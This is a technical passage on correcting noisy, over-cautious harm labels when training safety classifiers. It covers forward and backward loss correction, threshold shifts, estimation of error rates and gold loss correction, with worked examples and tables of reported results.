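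Forward correction's guarantee is weaker than backward correction's because it covers only the best possible student. For any other student, the forward loss on noisy labels doesn't estimate the clean loss. This matters when the student is too simple to represent the clean probabilities exactly. With unlimited data, backward correction would still give the student with the lowest clean loss, while forward correction might give a different one.

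In exchange, forward correction trains more stably. Its losses are bounded above and below. The loss on an "unsafe" label stays between 0.02 and 1.20 however confident the student is, which limits the effect of a false alarm on an obviously harmless request. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient pushes q toward the probability that the request is truly unsafe, given the label and the student's current estimate. At q = 0.2, this target is 0.45 for an "unsafe" label and 0.007 for a "safe" one. Both are valid probabilities, unlike backward correction's targets of −0.44 and 1.03.

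Patrini and colleagues also found that forward correction usually did better than backward correction. They doubt the reason is statistical, since both methods are optimal with infinite data. They suspect the cause is the matrix inversion in backward correction, which can produce coefficients of very different sizes, or the way that method changes the shape of the loss.

### Two classes need only a different threshold

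With two classes and class-conditional noise, there is a much simpler way to get the same decisions. Train the student on the weak labels with the ordinary loss, so that it learns the noisy probability. A clean probability of 0.5 corresponds to a noisy probability of ρ_s + 0.5 · (1 − ρ_s − ρ_u), which simplifies to

**threshold = (1 + ρ_s − ρ_u) / 2**

In the running example, this threshold is 0.64. An ideal student that flags a request when its noisy probability exceeds 0.64 makes the same decisions as an ideal student trained on clean labels with a threshold of 0.5.

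The same number can also be used as a weight. Natarajan and colleagues prove that if errors on "safe" labels count 0.64 and errors on "unsafe" labels count 0.36, the weighted error rate on noisy labels equals 0.34 times the clean error rate plus a constant, so lowering one lowers the other. In the example, the clean error rate is 20% for a student that flags nothing and 80% for a student that flags everything. Their weighted noisy error rates are 15.7% and 36.1%. The gap of 20.4 points is 0.34 times the 60-point gap between their clean error rates.

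In *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process*, Zhang, Lee and Agarwal (2021) extend the idea to any number of classes. They train normally, multiply the predicted noisy probabilities by the inverse of the transposed noise matrix, and choose the class with the highest result. Some of the resulting values may fall outside 0 to 1, but only their order affects the choice.

Their method can also weight one kind of error more heavily than the other, which for harm labels can reverse the direction of the correction. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the clean cutoff is 0.1, which becomes a noisy cutoff of 0.30 + 0.068, or about 0.37. A safety filter with this weighting should therefore flag more than an uncorrected student does at 0.5. The over-cautious labels are a problem for this filter only if the developer doesn't know what the student's scores mean.

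The threshold is fairly insensitive to errors in the rates. If the developer believed ρ_s was 0.40 when it was 0.30, the threshold would be 0.69, which corresponds to a clean cutoff of 0.57. Similarly, when Natarajan and colleagues gave their corrected losses the wrong rates, accuracy on six small benchmark datasets mostly stayed close to what it was with the true rates.

Neither the labeler's errors nor a new threshold changes the order of the requests. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) applies this to ranking problems, where the scores that best predict the noisy labels also give the best ranking under the clean labels. A team that only wants to send the riskiest 1% of requests to human reviewers doesn't need a correction. Menon and colleagues prove that the order also stays the same under a broad range of instance-dependent noise.

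The threshold is less robust. The labeler's 77% false-alarm rate on borderline requests is above the 0.64 threshold, so a student model that can't tell these requests apart would still refuse them after the correction.

### When a corrected loss is still worth having

The equivalence holds for an ideal student, but real students differ from the ideal in ways that can favor a corrected loss. Large networks are often overconfident. If most of a student's scores are near 0 or 1, few requests score between 0.50 and 0.64, so moving the threshold within that range changes almost no classifications. Zhang, Lee and Agarwal warn that overconfidence can make neural networks estimate noisy probabilities poorly.

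A student may also be too simple to fit the noisy probabilities. In the example, these range from 0.30 to 0.98, while the curve in logistic regression runs from 0 to 1, so logistic regression couldn't fit them even if it could fit the clean probabilities perfectly. Forward correction builds the limits of 0.30 and 0.98 into the loss, so the student only has to fit the clean probabilities.

Some models have no threshold to move. A chatbot that learns from harm labels when to refuse writes a reply instead of outputting a score that the developer can compare with 0.64, and what it learned from the labels is already in its weights. Moving the threshold also doesn't help when a classifier's probabilities feed into another system that relies on them being accurate.

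A corrected loss also makes it easy to combine weak and verified labels. Training can use the forward loss for weak labels and the ordinary loss for verified ones, and both push q toward the same clean probability. Gold loss correction uses this approach.

If none of these applies, adjusting the threshold is the better place to start, since it takes one line of code and no retraining. A developer with a few verified examples could tune the threshold on them without estimating either error rate.

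### Tests with artificial noise

Researchers established these methods by taking datasets with good labels, flipping some of the labels at known rates, and measuring accuracy on clean test data. Patrini and colleagues ran the test that most resembles over-cautious harm labels, using IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative. They flipped the labels of one sentiment 5% of the time and those of the other up to 40%. At 40%, the slope is 0.55, somewhat worse than in the running example.

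They tried two networks, a simple one based on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and one with an LSTM, which reads text in order. The table shows these results, along with image tests in which they changed the labels of certain classes to similar classes 60% of the time. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

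| Accuracy (%) | No correction | Backward, true T | Forward, true T | Backward, estimated T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word embeddings | 58.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 77.0 | 73.0 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 71.4 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| MNIST | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 67.4 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 66.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 18.5 | 15.9 |

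With word embeddings and no added noise, accuracy was 86.7%. The noise lowered accuracy by 28.6 points, and correction with the true matrix recovered about four fifths of those points. Correction with a matrix estimated from the noisy data recovered between half and two thirds. The estimates did much worse on MNIST and CIFAR-100, so knowing the true matrix T matters a lot when the noise is this heavy.

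The uncorrected accuracy of 58.1% is lower than the threshold argument predicts. An ideal student trained at a 40% error rate would misjudge only doubtful reviews, and there can't be enough of those to lower accuracy that far. The network probably also fitted individual wrong labels.

When Patrini and colleagues lowered the noise rate from 40% to 10%, correction raised the word-embedding network's score only slightly, from 85.0% to between 85.7% and 85.9%. The estimated error rates for BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, between about 11% and 15%, are much closer to 10% than to 40%. If correction works on harm labels as it does on film reviews, correcting those datasets as a whole may gain a percentage point or two at most.

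Zhang, Lee and Agarwal later repeated the image tests at more noise levels and added their prediction-time correction. In CIFAR-10 the noise swaps cats and dogs in both directions at the same rate, so that pair has its own slope, which is zero at a swap rate of 50% and negative above it. A negative slope is not a problem here because the noise matrix is known.

| Flip rate | Slope for cats and dogs | No correction | Backward | Forward | At prediction |
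|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 88.7 | 87.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 85.7 | 82.7 |
| 0.55 | −0.10 | 63.8 | 57.4 | 85.1 | 81.8 |
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 58.1 | 70.1 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| 0.65 | −0.30 | 54.8 | 74.9 | 87.1 | 84.0 |

Backward correction does worst where the slope is closest to zero, as expected from the variance argument. It improves as the slope moves away from zero, even though more labels are wrong. At three of the five noise levels, it does worse than no correction. Forward correction loses only a few points at any noise level, and correcting at prediction time is second best when the noise is heavy.

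On MNIST, with a much smaller network, the order was different. At a flip rate of 0.60, backward correction reached 90.7%, correction at prediction 89.3% and forward correction 87.5%. So backward correction's problems seem to come from combining it with a large network, as the lack of a lower bound on its loss would also suggest. Strong students are large networks, so forward correction looks like the safer default for harm labels, though neither paper tested them.

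### Overfitting with the right matrix

Forward correction also has a weakness: its advantage can disappear during long training, even with the exact matrix T. When Feng and colleagues trained image classifiers this way, accuracy peaked early, clearly above that of the uncorrected model, then fell until the two were equally bad.

For a single request labeled "unsafe", the forward loss is −ln(0.30 + 0.68q), which is lowest at q = 1. For one labeled "safe", the loss is lowest at q = 0. Similar requests with the opposite label keep q between these extremes, but they don't influence a student that memorizes each request separately. That student reproduces the weak labels, including the false alarms, just as it would without the correction. With two classes, this happens at any error rates that give a positive slope. Feng and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of classes when the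 noise is symmetric, meaning that every class has the same error rate and errors are spread evenly over the other classes.

Memorization leaves a visible trace, because it brings the training loss lower than an honest student could. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, turn this into a remedy. They work out the loss B that a perfect student would have on the noisy labels and replace the average loss on each batch of examples with its distance from B:

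bounded loss = | average forward loss on the batch − B |

Above B, training proceeds as usual. Below B, the gradient changes sign and the student partly unlearns what it has just fitted.

The formula for B assumes that every example clearly belongs to one class and that the noise is symmetric, so it requires only the overall error rate. In the running example, 24.4% of the labels are wrong, which gives B = 0.56. Because the errors are actually asymmetric, a perfect student would reach a loss of 0.51, while a student that memorized every label would reach 0.21. A bound of 0.56 would therefore stop training slightly too early. Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate the 0.51 directly, although truly ambiguous requests would raise it.

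Toner and Storkey's bound raised the accuracy of forward correction from 75.1% to 82.2% on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. The gain was 2 points at 20% noise, and it was usually smaller on simpler images. But adding the bound to plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise gave worse results than using no bound. Toner and Storkey had expected this because their formula fits symmetric noise best.

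*Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the bound with other remedies, training on CIFAR-10 with the true matrix. The alternatives include early stopping, Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels, and the paper's own method, SPMR. SPMR selects training examples where the matrix and the student's prediction together suggest that the label is wrong. It then pushes the student toward the more likely class, and does so harder when the evidence is clearer.

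| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | 50% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, full training | 89.1 | 68.4 | 87.5 |
| Forward, early stopping | 90.0 | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| Forward, loss bound | 90.4 | 71.7 | – |
| Forward, Mixup and early stopping | 90.9 | 73.7 | 88.8 |
| SPMR | 91.6 | 75.4 | 90.2 |

The bound and early stopping work about equally well. Early stopping is simpler, but Zhang, Li and colleagues used 1,000 clean images to choose the stopping point. A developer without verified labels could stop when the forward loss on held-out weak labels begins to rise, because corrected losses allow validation on noisy data, as Patrini and colleagues point out.

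For the invented labeler, SPMR would treat an "unsafe" label as doubtful once the student put the probability of harm below 23%, but a "safe" label only once the student put it above 97%. This asymmetry suits over-cautious labels. The risk is that the student becomes more confident in its own mistakes, some of which would be harmful examples it judges safe.

Feng and colleagues' remedy was to start from a pretrained network and add Mixup. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, this raised forward correction from 87.2% to 93.1%, though some of that gain must come from the pretraining. When they froze the pretrained network and trained only a final layer, accuracy was 80.2%, below the 85.0% of an uncorrected model. With 90% symmetric noise, however, the frozen version was by far the better of the two, at 82.5% against 68.5%. Freezing seems to help when memorization is the main danger and to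 hurt when the final layer alone can't learn the task.

They also tried collecting more labels for each example. As the number rose from one to ten, the accuracy of forward correction approached that of a model trained only on the correctly labeled examples. Weak labels are cheap, so harm labels could be collected this way too, but the method only works if the errors are independent. If the same over-cautious model labels an example ten times, it will mostly repeat the same false alarm.

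### Language models

A strong student trained on harm labels is usually a pretrained language model that is fine-tuned briefly. This should limit memorization, because it is closer to Feng and colleagues' remedy than to training from scratch, but we can't tell from the image results by how much.

Forward correction extends easily to language models. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) applies it to next-token prediction, where a token is a word or part of a word. The paper treats the tokens in a closed model's training data as noisy versions of the tokens wanted for a new task, and uses a matrix of the probabilities that each wanted token turns into every other token. Harm labels need only a two-by-two matrix. If a safety classifier answers "safe" or "unsafe", a developer can take the model's probabilities for those two words, rescale them to sum to one, and apply the correction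 above.

Evidence from realistic label errors is starting to appear. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested CANOLA on six image and text datasets. They labeled five of these with automated annotation tools instead of flipping labels at random. CANOLA estimates a noise matrix and builds it into the training loss. Once the loss settles, it blends the model's predictions with the original labels and repeats the process. On average it removed about a quarter of the label errors.

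Automated annotators probably make mistakes that depend on the example, as a weak harm labeler does, so CANOLA's test is more relevant than one with random flips. But CANOLA combines a corrected loss with repeated relabeling, and we can't tell from its average result how much the loss contributed. Removing a quarter of the errors is also modest next to the IMDB result, where correction with the true matrix recovered four fifths of the lost accuracy. The two measures differ, though, and the IMDB test used random flips at known rates, which are about the easiest kind of noise to correct.

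## Estimating the error rates without verified labels

In Patrini and colleagues' tests, corrections often did much worse with an estimated noise matrix than with the true one. Several methods estimate ρ_s and ρ_u from the weak labels alone, which would avoid checking labels by hand, but each needs an extra assumption about the requests or the labeler. Over-cautious harm labels tend to violate these assumptions in a way that hides the false alarms.

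### Why the weak labels are not enough

With unlimited weak labels, a student could learn P(labeled unsafe | x) exactly for every request. But the identity behind the corrections builds this one number out of three unknowns:

P(labeled unsafe | x) = ρ_s + (1 − ρ_s − ρ_u) · P(truly unsafe | x)

Suppose a dataset has three kinds of request, which the labeler flags 30%, 64% and 98% of the time. The last three columns show how likely a request of each kind is to be truly unsafe under three pairs of error rates.

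| How often the labeler flags it | ρ_s = 0.30, ρ_u = 0.02 | ρ_s = 0.10, ρ_u = 0.02 | ρ_s = 0, ρ_u = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 64% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 98% | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

The first pair describes the over-cautious labeler from the running example. Under the last pair, the labeler makes no mistakes, and 30% of the mildest requests really are harmful. All three pairs predict the same labels, so more weak labels can't help us choose between them. If 43.6% of the labels are "unsafe", as in the running example, the true share of unsafe requests could be 20%, 38% or 43.6%.

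More generally, ρ_s can be anything from zero to the lowest flag rate of any kind of request, and ρ_u can be anything from zero to one minus the highest flag rate. *Dual T* (2020) gives the version for any number of classes, in which part of the noise matrix can be moved into the clean probabilities without changing the noisy probabilities.

The usual solution is to assume that some requests are certainly safe and others certainly unsafe. The lowest flag rate then equals ρ_s, and only the first pair in the table remains possible. Blanchard and colleagues use a weaker condition, mutual irreducibility, which roughly means that neither class is partly made up of the other. They show that the rates can be estimated if this condition holds and the labels are mostly correct on average. Assuming mutual irreducibility amounts to choosing the largest error rates that the data allow.

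All of this assumes class-conditional noise. If every request can have its own error rates, almost any clean probabilities will fit, as Xia, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?*

### Anchor points

An anchor point is an example that belongs to one class with certainty. Patrini and colleagues estimate the noise matrix by looking for such examples with a network trained on the noisy labels. For harm labels, the procedure would be:

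1. Train a network on the weak labels with the ordinary loss.
2. Run it on a large set of requests. These need no labels, and the training set will do.
3. Find the request with the highest predicted probability of a "safe" label. Its predicted probability of an "unsafe" label is the estimate of ρ_s.
4. Find the request with the highest predicted probability of an "unsafe" label. Its predicted probability of a "safe" label is the estimate of ρ_u.

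The most extreme prediction may be a fluke, so Patrini and colleagues usually took the example at the 97th percentile instead. This worked very badly on CIFAR-100, so they went back to the maximum there. They suspected the cause was too few images per class. Another likely reason is that each class makes up only 1% of the images, so the example at the 97th percentile will often belong to another class. The same could happen with rare harms. If 2% of requests were truly unsafe, the request at the 97th percentile would probably be safe, and in the running example the estimate of ρ_u would be about 0.70 instead of 0.02.

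The estimate is too high if the chosen request isn't a true anchor. A request with a 10% chance of being harmful would give a ρ_s of 0.37 instead of 0.30. An overconfident network makes the estimate too low, since it might predict a 5% chance of an "unsafe" label where the real chance is 30%. Patrini and colleagues consider the assumption that the network is accurate the harder of their two assumptions to justify.

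Xia and colleagues tested how much the anchors matter by removing the 20% of CIFAR images that most clearly belonged to their class. With half the labels wrong, the accuracy of forward correction fell from 77.9% to 74.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.7% to 39.3% on CIFAR-100. Some of that drop may come from training on fewer, harder images.

### Revising the anchor estimate

Xia and colleagues' own method, T-revision, treats the anchor estimate as a first guess. It adds a small adjustment to each entry of the matrix and learns the adjustments together with the classifier. The loss for each example is multiplied by a weight:

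weight = clean probability of the observed label / noisy probability of the observed label

If a request has a 0.2 chance of being unsafe, the running example's rates give an "unsafe" label a weight of 0.2 / 0.436, or 0.46, and a "safe" label a weight of 0.8 / 0.564, or 1.42. Training therefore gives less weight to labels that are more likely to be false alarms. It stops when the model predicts the noisy labels most accurately on held-out data.

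With the likely anchors removed, revision raised the accuracy of forward correction back to 77.1% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photos with naturally noisy labels, it raised the accuracy of the weighted loss from 71.0% to 74.2%, although the first guess there came from 50,000 verified labels. Revision doesn't remove the ambiguity in the table above, because all three explanations predict held-out weak labels equally well. Xia and colleagues assume that a good matrix should make the clean loss small, which in effect favors explanations with more label noise and clearer classes.

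*Dual T* deals with the network's inaccurate probabilities instead. The method adds an intermediate step, the label that the network itself predicts, and multiplies two matrices:

- The first gives the network's predicted probabilities at the anchor points.
- The second gives the share of each observed label among the examples with each predicted label, which takes only counting.

Suppose an overconfident network gives the safe anchor a 5% chance of an "unsafe" label, so the plain anchor estimate of ρ_s is 0.05. If 30% of the requests it predicts "safe" and 98% of those it predicts "unsafe" carry an "unsafe" label, the combined estimate is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.98, or about 0.33, which is much closer to the true value of 0.30.

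The method assumes that once we know the predicted label, the true class provides no further information about the observed label. That assumption fails for a well-calibrated network, whose probabilities match the actual frequencies. Such a network would give the safe anchor the correct 30%, and the formula would then count the noise twice and estimate 0.50. In the experiments, though, Dual-T usually had a lower estimation error than the plain anchor method, except on CIFAR-100 with small samples. Its effect on forward correction varied. When 45% of each class had been relabeled as one other class, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 91.9% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, but only from 54.7% to 55.8% on CIFAR-10.

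### Agreement between similar requests

Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, estimate error rates without anchors by looking at how often similar examples have the same label. They represent each example as a list of numbers taken from a network, find its two nearest neighbors, and assume that all three have the same true class. If the labeler's errors on the three are independent, disagreements among their labels show how often it makes mistakes.

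With two classes, three frequencies are enough. Let π be the share of requests that are truly unsafe, and let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the probabilities that one, two and three neighboring requests are all labeled "unsafe":

m₁ = π(1 − ρ_u) + (1 − π)ρ_s

m₂ = π(1 − ρ_u)² + (1 − π)ρ_s²

m₃ = π(1 − ρ_u)³ + (1 − π)ρ_s³

In the running example, with false alarms spread evenly over safe requests, these are 0.436, 0.264 and 0.210. Zhu, Song and Liu solve the general system by gradient descent, but the two-class case can be done by hand. The two flag rates, ρ_s and 1 − ρ_u, have

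sum = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) = 1.28

product = sum × m₁ − m₂ = 0.294

The only two numbers with that sum and product are 0.30 and 0.98. The slope has to be positive, so ρ_s is the smaller one, 0.30.

Pairs of neighbors would not be enough, because a labeler with ρ_s = 0.26 and ρ_u = 0.15, on traffic that is 30% unsafe, gives the same m₁ and m₂. Only m₃ differs, at 0.197 instead of 0.210, so the estimate depends on a fairly small difference in how often three labels agree. *InstanT* (2023) presents Liu and colleagues' general proof that three labels per example are enough to determine the matrix but two are not.

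The method's main advantage is that it uses most of the dataset rather than a few extreme examples. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, while an anchor method's shrinks with the square root of the number of anchors. It also did well on real human labeling errors. Zhu, Song and Liu paid crowdworkers to relabel CIFAR-10, and forward correction with the estimated matrix reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for forward correction with an anchor estimate and 83.5% without correction.

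How often the assumption about neighbors holds depends on the representation. The three examples shared a true class in nearly all the CIFAR-10 triples when the network was trained on clean labels, but in only about 79% of them when 40% of the training labels were wrong.

### Measured errors on text

Text is harder because its representations mix useful information with a lot that is unrelated to the class. *Beyond Images* (Zhu, Wang and Liu, 2022) adapts the neighbor method to text by transforming the representation into uncorrelated directions, measuring how strongly each direction is related to the noisy labels, and giving the weakly related ones less weight when looking for neighbors.

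The noisy labels are good enough for this ranking. For one of the measures used, which is based on total variation, class-conditional noise multiplies every direction's score by 1 − ρ_s − ρ_u. In the running example, every score shrinks to 68% of its clean value, so the order stays the same.

They tested the method by adding class-conditional noise to datasets with known labels. The text datasets in the table are AG's News, which has four kinds of news story, and DBpedia, which has encyclopedia entries. The last row shows the average results for seven two-class tabular datasets. With two classes, the error measure is the average of the errors in ρ_s and ρ_u. Confident learning, which is related to the anchor method, uses many examples the network is confident about.

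| Estimation error | T-revision | Confident learning | Neighbors | Neighbors, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, 18% noise | 0.104 | 0.114 | 0.133 | 0.084 |
| AG's News, 30% noise | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.065 |
| AG's News, 54% noise | 0.140 | 0.138 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
| DBpedia, low noise | 0.068 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.025 |
| DBpedia, medium noise | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.063 | 0.023 |
| Tabular data, rates of 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.048 |

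Assuming that the labeler in the running example made no mistakes would give an error of 0.16. The reweighted method's error is clearly lower in all of these tests. The other methods are often off by 0.1 or more, which could be most of the noise in a dataset like BeaverTails, where the estimated rates are 15% and 11%. Oddly, some errors are larger when there is less noise. Zhu, Wang and Liu suggest that the original labels already contained mistakes, which would make the "true" matrix slightly wrong.

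There is little evidence on text. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023), in *AQuA*, found fewer than 15 label-noise studies that used it. Zhu, Wang and Liu's benchmarks include Jigsaw's online comments, which people had rated for toxicity, but the noise was also artificial and added at random within each class, so this test can't show what happens when a labeler reacts to alarming words.

### When "safe" labels are almost pure

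A very cautious labeler misses almost no unsafe requests, which simplifies the problem. In the running example, the "safe" labels are 99.3% correct, while the requests labeled "unsafe" are a mixture of both classes. If we treat the "safe" labels as correct and ignore the "unsafe" labels, we have a sample of safe requests and a set of unlabeled requests from both classes. This is called learning from positive and unlabeled data, and here the "positive" class is the safe one.

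Elkan and Noto (2008) proposed an estimator for this setting. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) explains that the estimator assumes only positive examples are labeled, which here means a miss rate of zero, and that the labeled examples are a random sample of all the positives. Every truly safe request then has the same chance, 1 − ρ_s, of being labeled "safe".

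One can estimate that chance by training a classifier to predict which requests have a "safe" label, then averaging its predictions over held-out requests that do have one. In the running example the average is 0.695, which gives a ρ_s of 0.305, so the 2% miss rate has little effect on the estimate. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) points out that the average is only right if each of those requests is certain to be positive, which here means safe. Where the classes overlap, the predictions are lower and the estimate of ρ_s is too high.

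The other approach is to estimate the makeup of the mixture directly. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) describes the task as fitting a mixture with two components, and Blanchard and colleagues base their estimates of label noise on the same problem. Since the "safe" labels show what safe requests look like, we can estimate the largest share of the "unsafe" pile that could consist of such requests. The kind of request that is rarest in the "unsafe" pile relative to the "safe" one sets this limit. In the running example, the limit is about 55%, or 2,400 of the 4,360 flagged requests. Dividing 2,400 by the 8,000 safe requests gives an error rate of 0.30.

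Methods of this kind usually estimate the proportion first and then train the classifier. *Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior* (2018) instead alternates between the two steps. Both approaches require the requests labeled "safe" to be representative of safe requests in general.

### How harmless requests hide the false alarms

The calculations so far spread the false alarms evenly over safe requests. In the more realistic version of the running example, the labeler flags 77% of the 3,000 borderline safe requests and 2% of the other 5,000.

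The anchor method uses the request most likely to be labeled "safe", such as a pancake recipe. The labeler flags such requests 2% of the time, so the estimate of ρ_s is 0.02. That rate is correct for pancake recipes but leaves out nearly all the false alarms. Choosing a lower percentile doesn't help, because the flag rate is 2% for the mildest half of the requests and then jumps to 77%, so no request has a rate near 0.30.

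With ρ_s and ρ_u both estimated at 0.02, the corrected threshold is (1 + 0.02 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.50, the same as the uncorrected threshold. The student therefore refuses borderline requests just as it would have without the correction.

The other methods have similar trouble. The table shows what each would estimate with unlimited data and an ideal network that can recognize the three kinds of request but can't predict which borderline requests the labeler will flag. The estimate for the neighbor method also assumes that neighbors are always the same kind of request.

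| Estimate of ρ_s (true value 0.30) | False alarms spread evenly | False alarms mostly on borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor point | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Neighbor agreement | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Mixture proportion | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Elkan and Noto | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The mixture estimate fails because harmless requests are rare among those labeled "unsafe". They make up 87% of the requests labeled "safe" but only 2% of those labeled "unsafe", so a typical sample of truly safe requests could account for at most about 3% of the "unsafe" group. Elkan and Noto's estimator does somewhat better because 700 borderline requests are labeled "safe" and pull the average down. But borderline requests are only 12% of the requests labeled "safe", compared with 37.5% of all truly safe requests.

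Neighbor agreement gives the most misleading result. Borderline requests mostly have "unsafe" labels, much like harmful ones, and the equations allow for only two groups. The best fit therefore groups borderline requests with harmful ones, and estimates that 48% of requests are unsafe, with a false-alarm rate of 3% and a miss rate of 12%. This makes the labeler look too lenient and lowers the corrected threshold to 0.46. A student with this correction would refuse slightly more than one with no correction.

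These calculations use an invented dataset, but Lek and colleagues' tests showed that real classifiers also have uneven false-alarm rates. The size of the error in the estimate depends on how uneven those rates are.

### Which assumptions harm labels are likely to meet

Most harm datasets probably contain anchor points, since requests for recipes are safe and some other requests are plainly dangerous under any policy. The labels are also usually right more often than wrong, unless they come from comparisons between pairs of responses. These two conditions get the most emphasis in the theory, but they help little if the clearest examples have different error rates from the rest.

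The assumption about neighbors is less secure. Questions about killing a computer process and killing a person use similar words, so a weak representation could place them close together. A strong student's representations should separate them better than the BERT representations that Zhu, Wang and Liu used.

Independent errors are even less likely when one model supplies all the labels. If a phrase in one request sets off a false alarm, it will probably do the same in a close paraphrase. In the extreme case, where neighbors always get the same label, m₁, m₂ and m₃ are equal and the estimates of both error rates are zero, however many labels are wrong. Using several unrelated labelers would help, but only if they don't all react to the same words.

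One option is to estimate the rates separately for different kinds of request. Zhu, Song and Liu take a similar approach, dividing the data into neighborhoods and estimating a matrix for each. On CIFAR-10 with 60% instance-dependent noise, forward correction reached 77.4% accuracy with 300 local matrices, compared with 70.7% with a single matrix. But their guarantee requires the correct label to be the most common one for each true class in every neighborhood. A labeler that flags 77% of safe borderline requests breaks this condition in neighborhoods made up of such requests, which most need the correction.

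The positive-unlabeled view fits only labelers that rarely miss harmful content. The estimated miss rates for BeaverTails and SafeRLHF are about 11%, which is too high to assume that all their "safe" labels are correct.

A developer can check some of this without verified labels. An estimated ρ_s above the share of requests labeled "unsafe" is a warning sign, as in Zhu and colleagues' estimates for Civil Comments. The developer can also check the network's calibration by comparing its predictions with held-out weak labels. If a well-calibrated network gives an anchor estimate of 0.30, the labeler is probably flagging even the mildest requests about 30% of the time, and over-caution is widespread. An estimate of 0.02 is much less informative, because it could come from a good labeler or from one that flags three quarters of borderline requests.

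## Gold loss correction: using a small trusted set

In the running example, the anchor method estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.02 instead of the true 0.30 because it used only the mildest requests. A small trusted set avoids this mistake because it includes verified safe requests of every kind, which show how often the labeler wrongly flags them on average. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) used this idea in a training method called gold loss correction (GLC).

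### The three steps

1. Train a first network on the weak labels with the ordinary loss, so that it learns to predict how the labeler would mark a request.
2. Run this network on the trusted set. For each true class, average the predicted probabilities of the two labels. The averages form that class's row of the noise matrix.
3. Train a new network on all the data, with the forward loss for weak labels and the ordinary loss for trusted ones.

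To work out one row, take the version of the running example in which the labeler flags 77% of borderline safe requests and 2% of the other safe ones. Suppose the trusted set contains eight verified-safe requests, three of them borderline, which matches the proportion in the full dataset. A well-trained first network gives each borderline request a 0.767 probability of an "unsafe" label and each of the others a probability of 0.02. The average is

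(3 × 0.767 + 5 × 0.02) / 8 = **0.30**

so the row for truly safe requests is 0.70 and 0.30. Verified-unsafe requests give the other row in the same way, about 0.02 and 0.98.

A developer could instead count how often the weak labeler flags the trusted requests. With eight requests, the count could give 2/8 or 3/8 but not 0.30. Averages of the first network's probabilities vary less from one trusted set to the next because the network learned from thousands of weak labels. They also don't require running the labeler again, which helps if the labels came from annotators who have since left. But the count is correct on average even if the network's probabilities are wrong, so it's a useful check if the labeler is still available.

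In the third step, the weak labels alone would still teach the new network to refuse borderline requests, because 77% of those requests are labeled "unsafe" and the corrected threshold for refusing is 64%. For an ideal student that can't tell one safe borderline request from another, the trusted examples outweigh the weak labels once there are about 19 verified borderline requests for every 100 weakly labeled ones. Without the correction, it would take 53. Repeating the verified examples can partly make up for having too few, unless the network memorizes them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that repeating trusted images helped on Clothing1M's clothing photos. They also point out that training on trusted examples without correction lets GLC handle some instance-dependent noise, although most of its gains in their experiments came from the estimated matrix.

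### The estimate and the correction assume different things

The false-alarm rate is an average, over truly safe requests, of the chance that the labeler marks each one "unsafe". The first network has never seen a true label, so it can only predict that chance from the text. Its prediction is the right one to average if the true label adds nothing to what the text already tells us about the weak label:

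P(weak label | text, true label) = P(weak label | text)

A labeler that sees only the text satisfies this condition, since it has no other information about the true label. Annotators who see more than the network does may violate it. Suppose two users send the same message, but only one revealed a harmful plan earlier in the conversation. Annotators who read both conversations label both messages correctly. A network that sees only the final message gives each a 0.5 probability of "unsafe", so averaging produces an estimate of 0.5 for both error rates, although the annotators made no mistakes. This problem doesn't occur if the text alone determines the true label.

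The forward correction in the third step also assumes that the error rate is constant within each class (class-conditional noise). A labeler that reacts to alarming words breaks this assumption even if it sees only the text. For the labeler in the running example, GLC therefore estimates the average false-alarm rate correctly but wrongly applies it to every safe request.

Real labels show the same problem. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) used Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, to label 1.25 million online comments from their text alone. The model flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain the word "you" or a related form, but 51% of those with four or more such words. Its overall false-alarm rate was about 19%, which is too high for the first group and far too low for the second.

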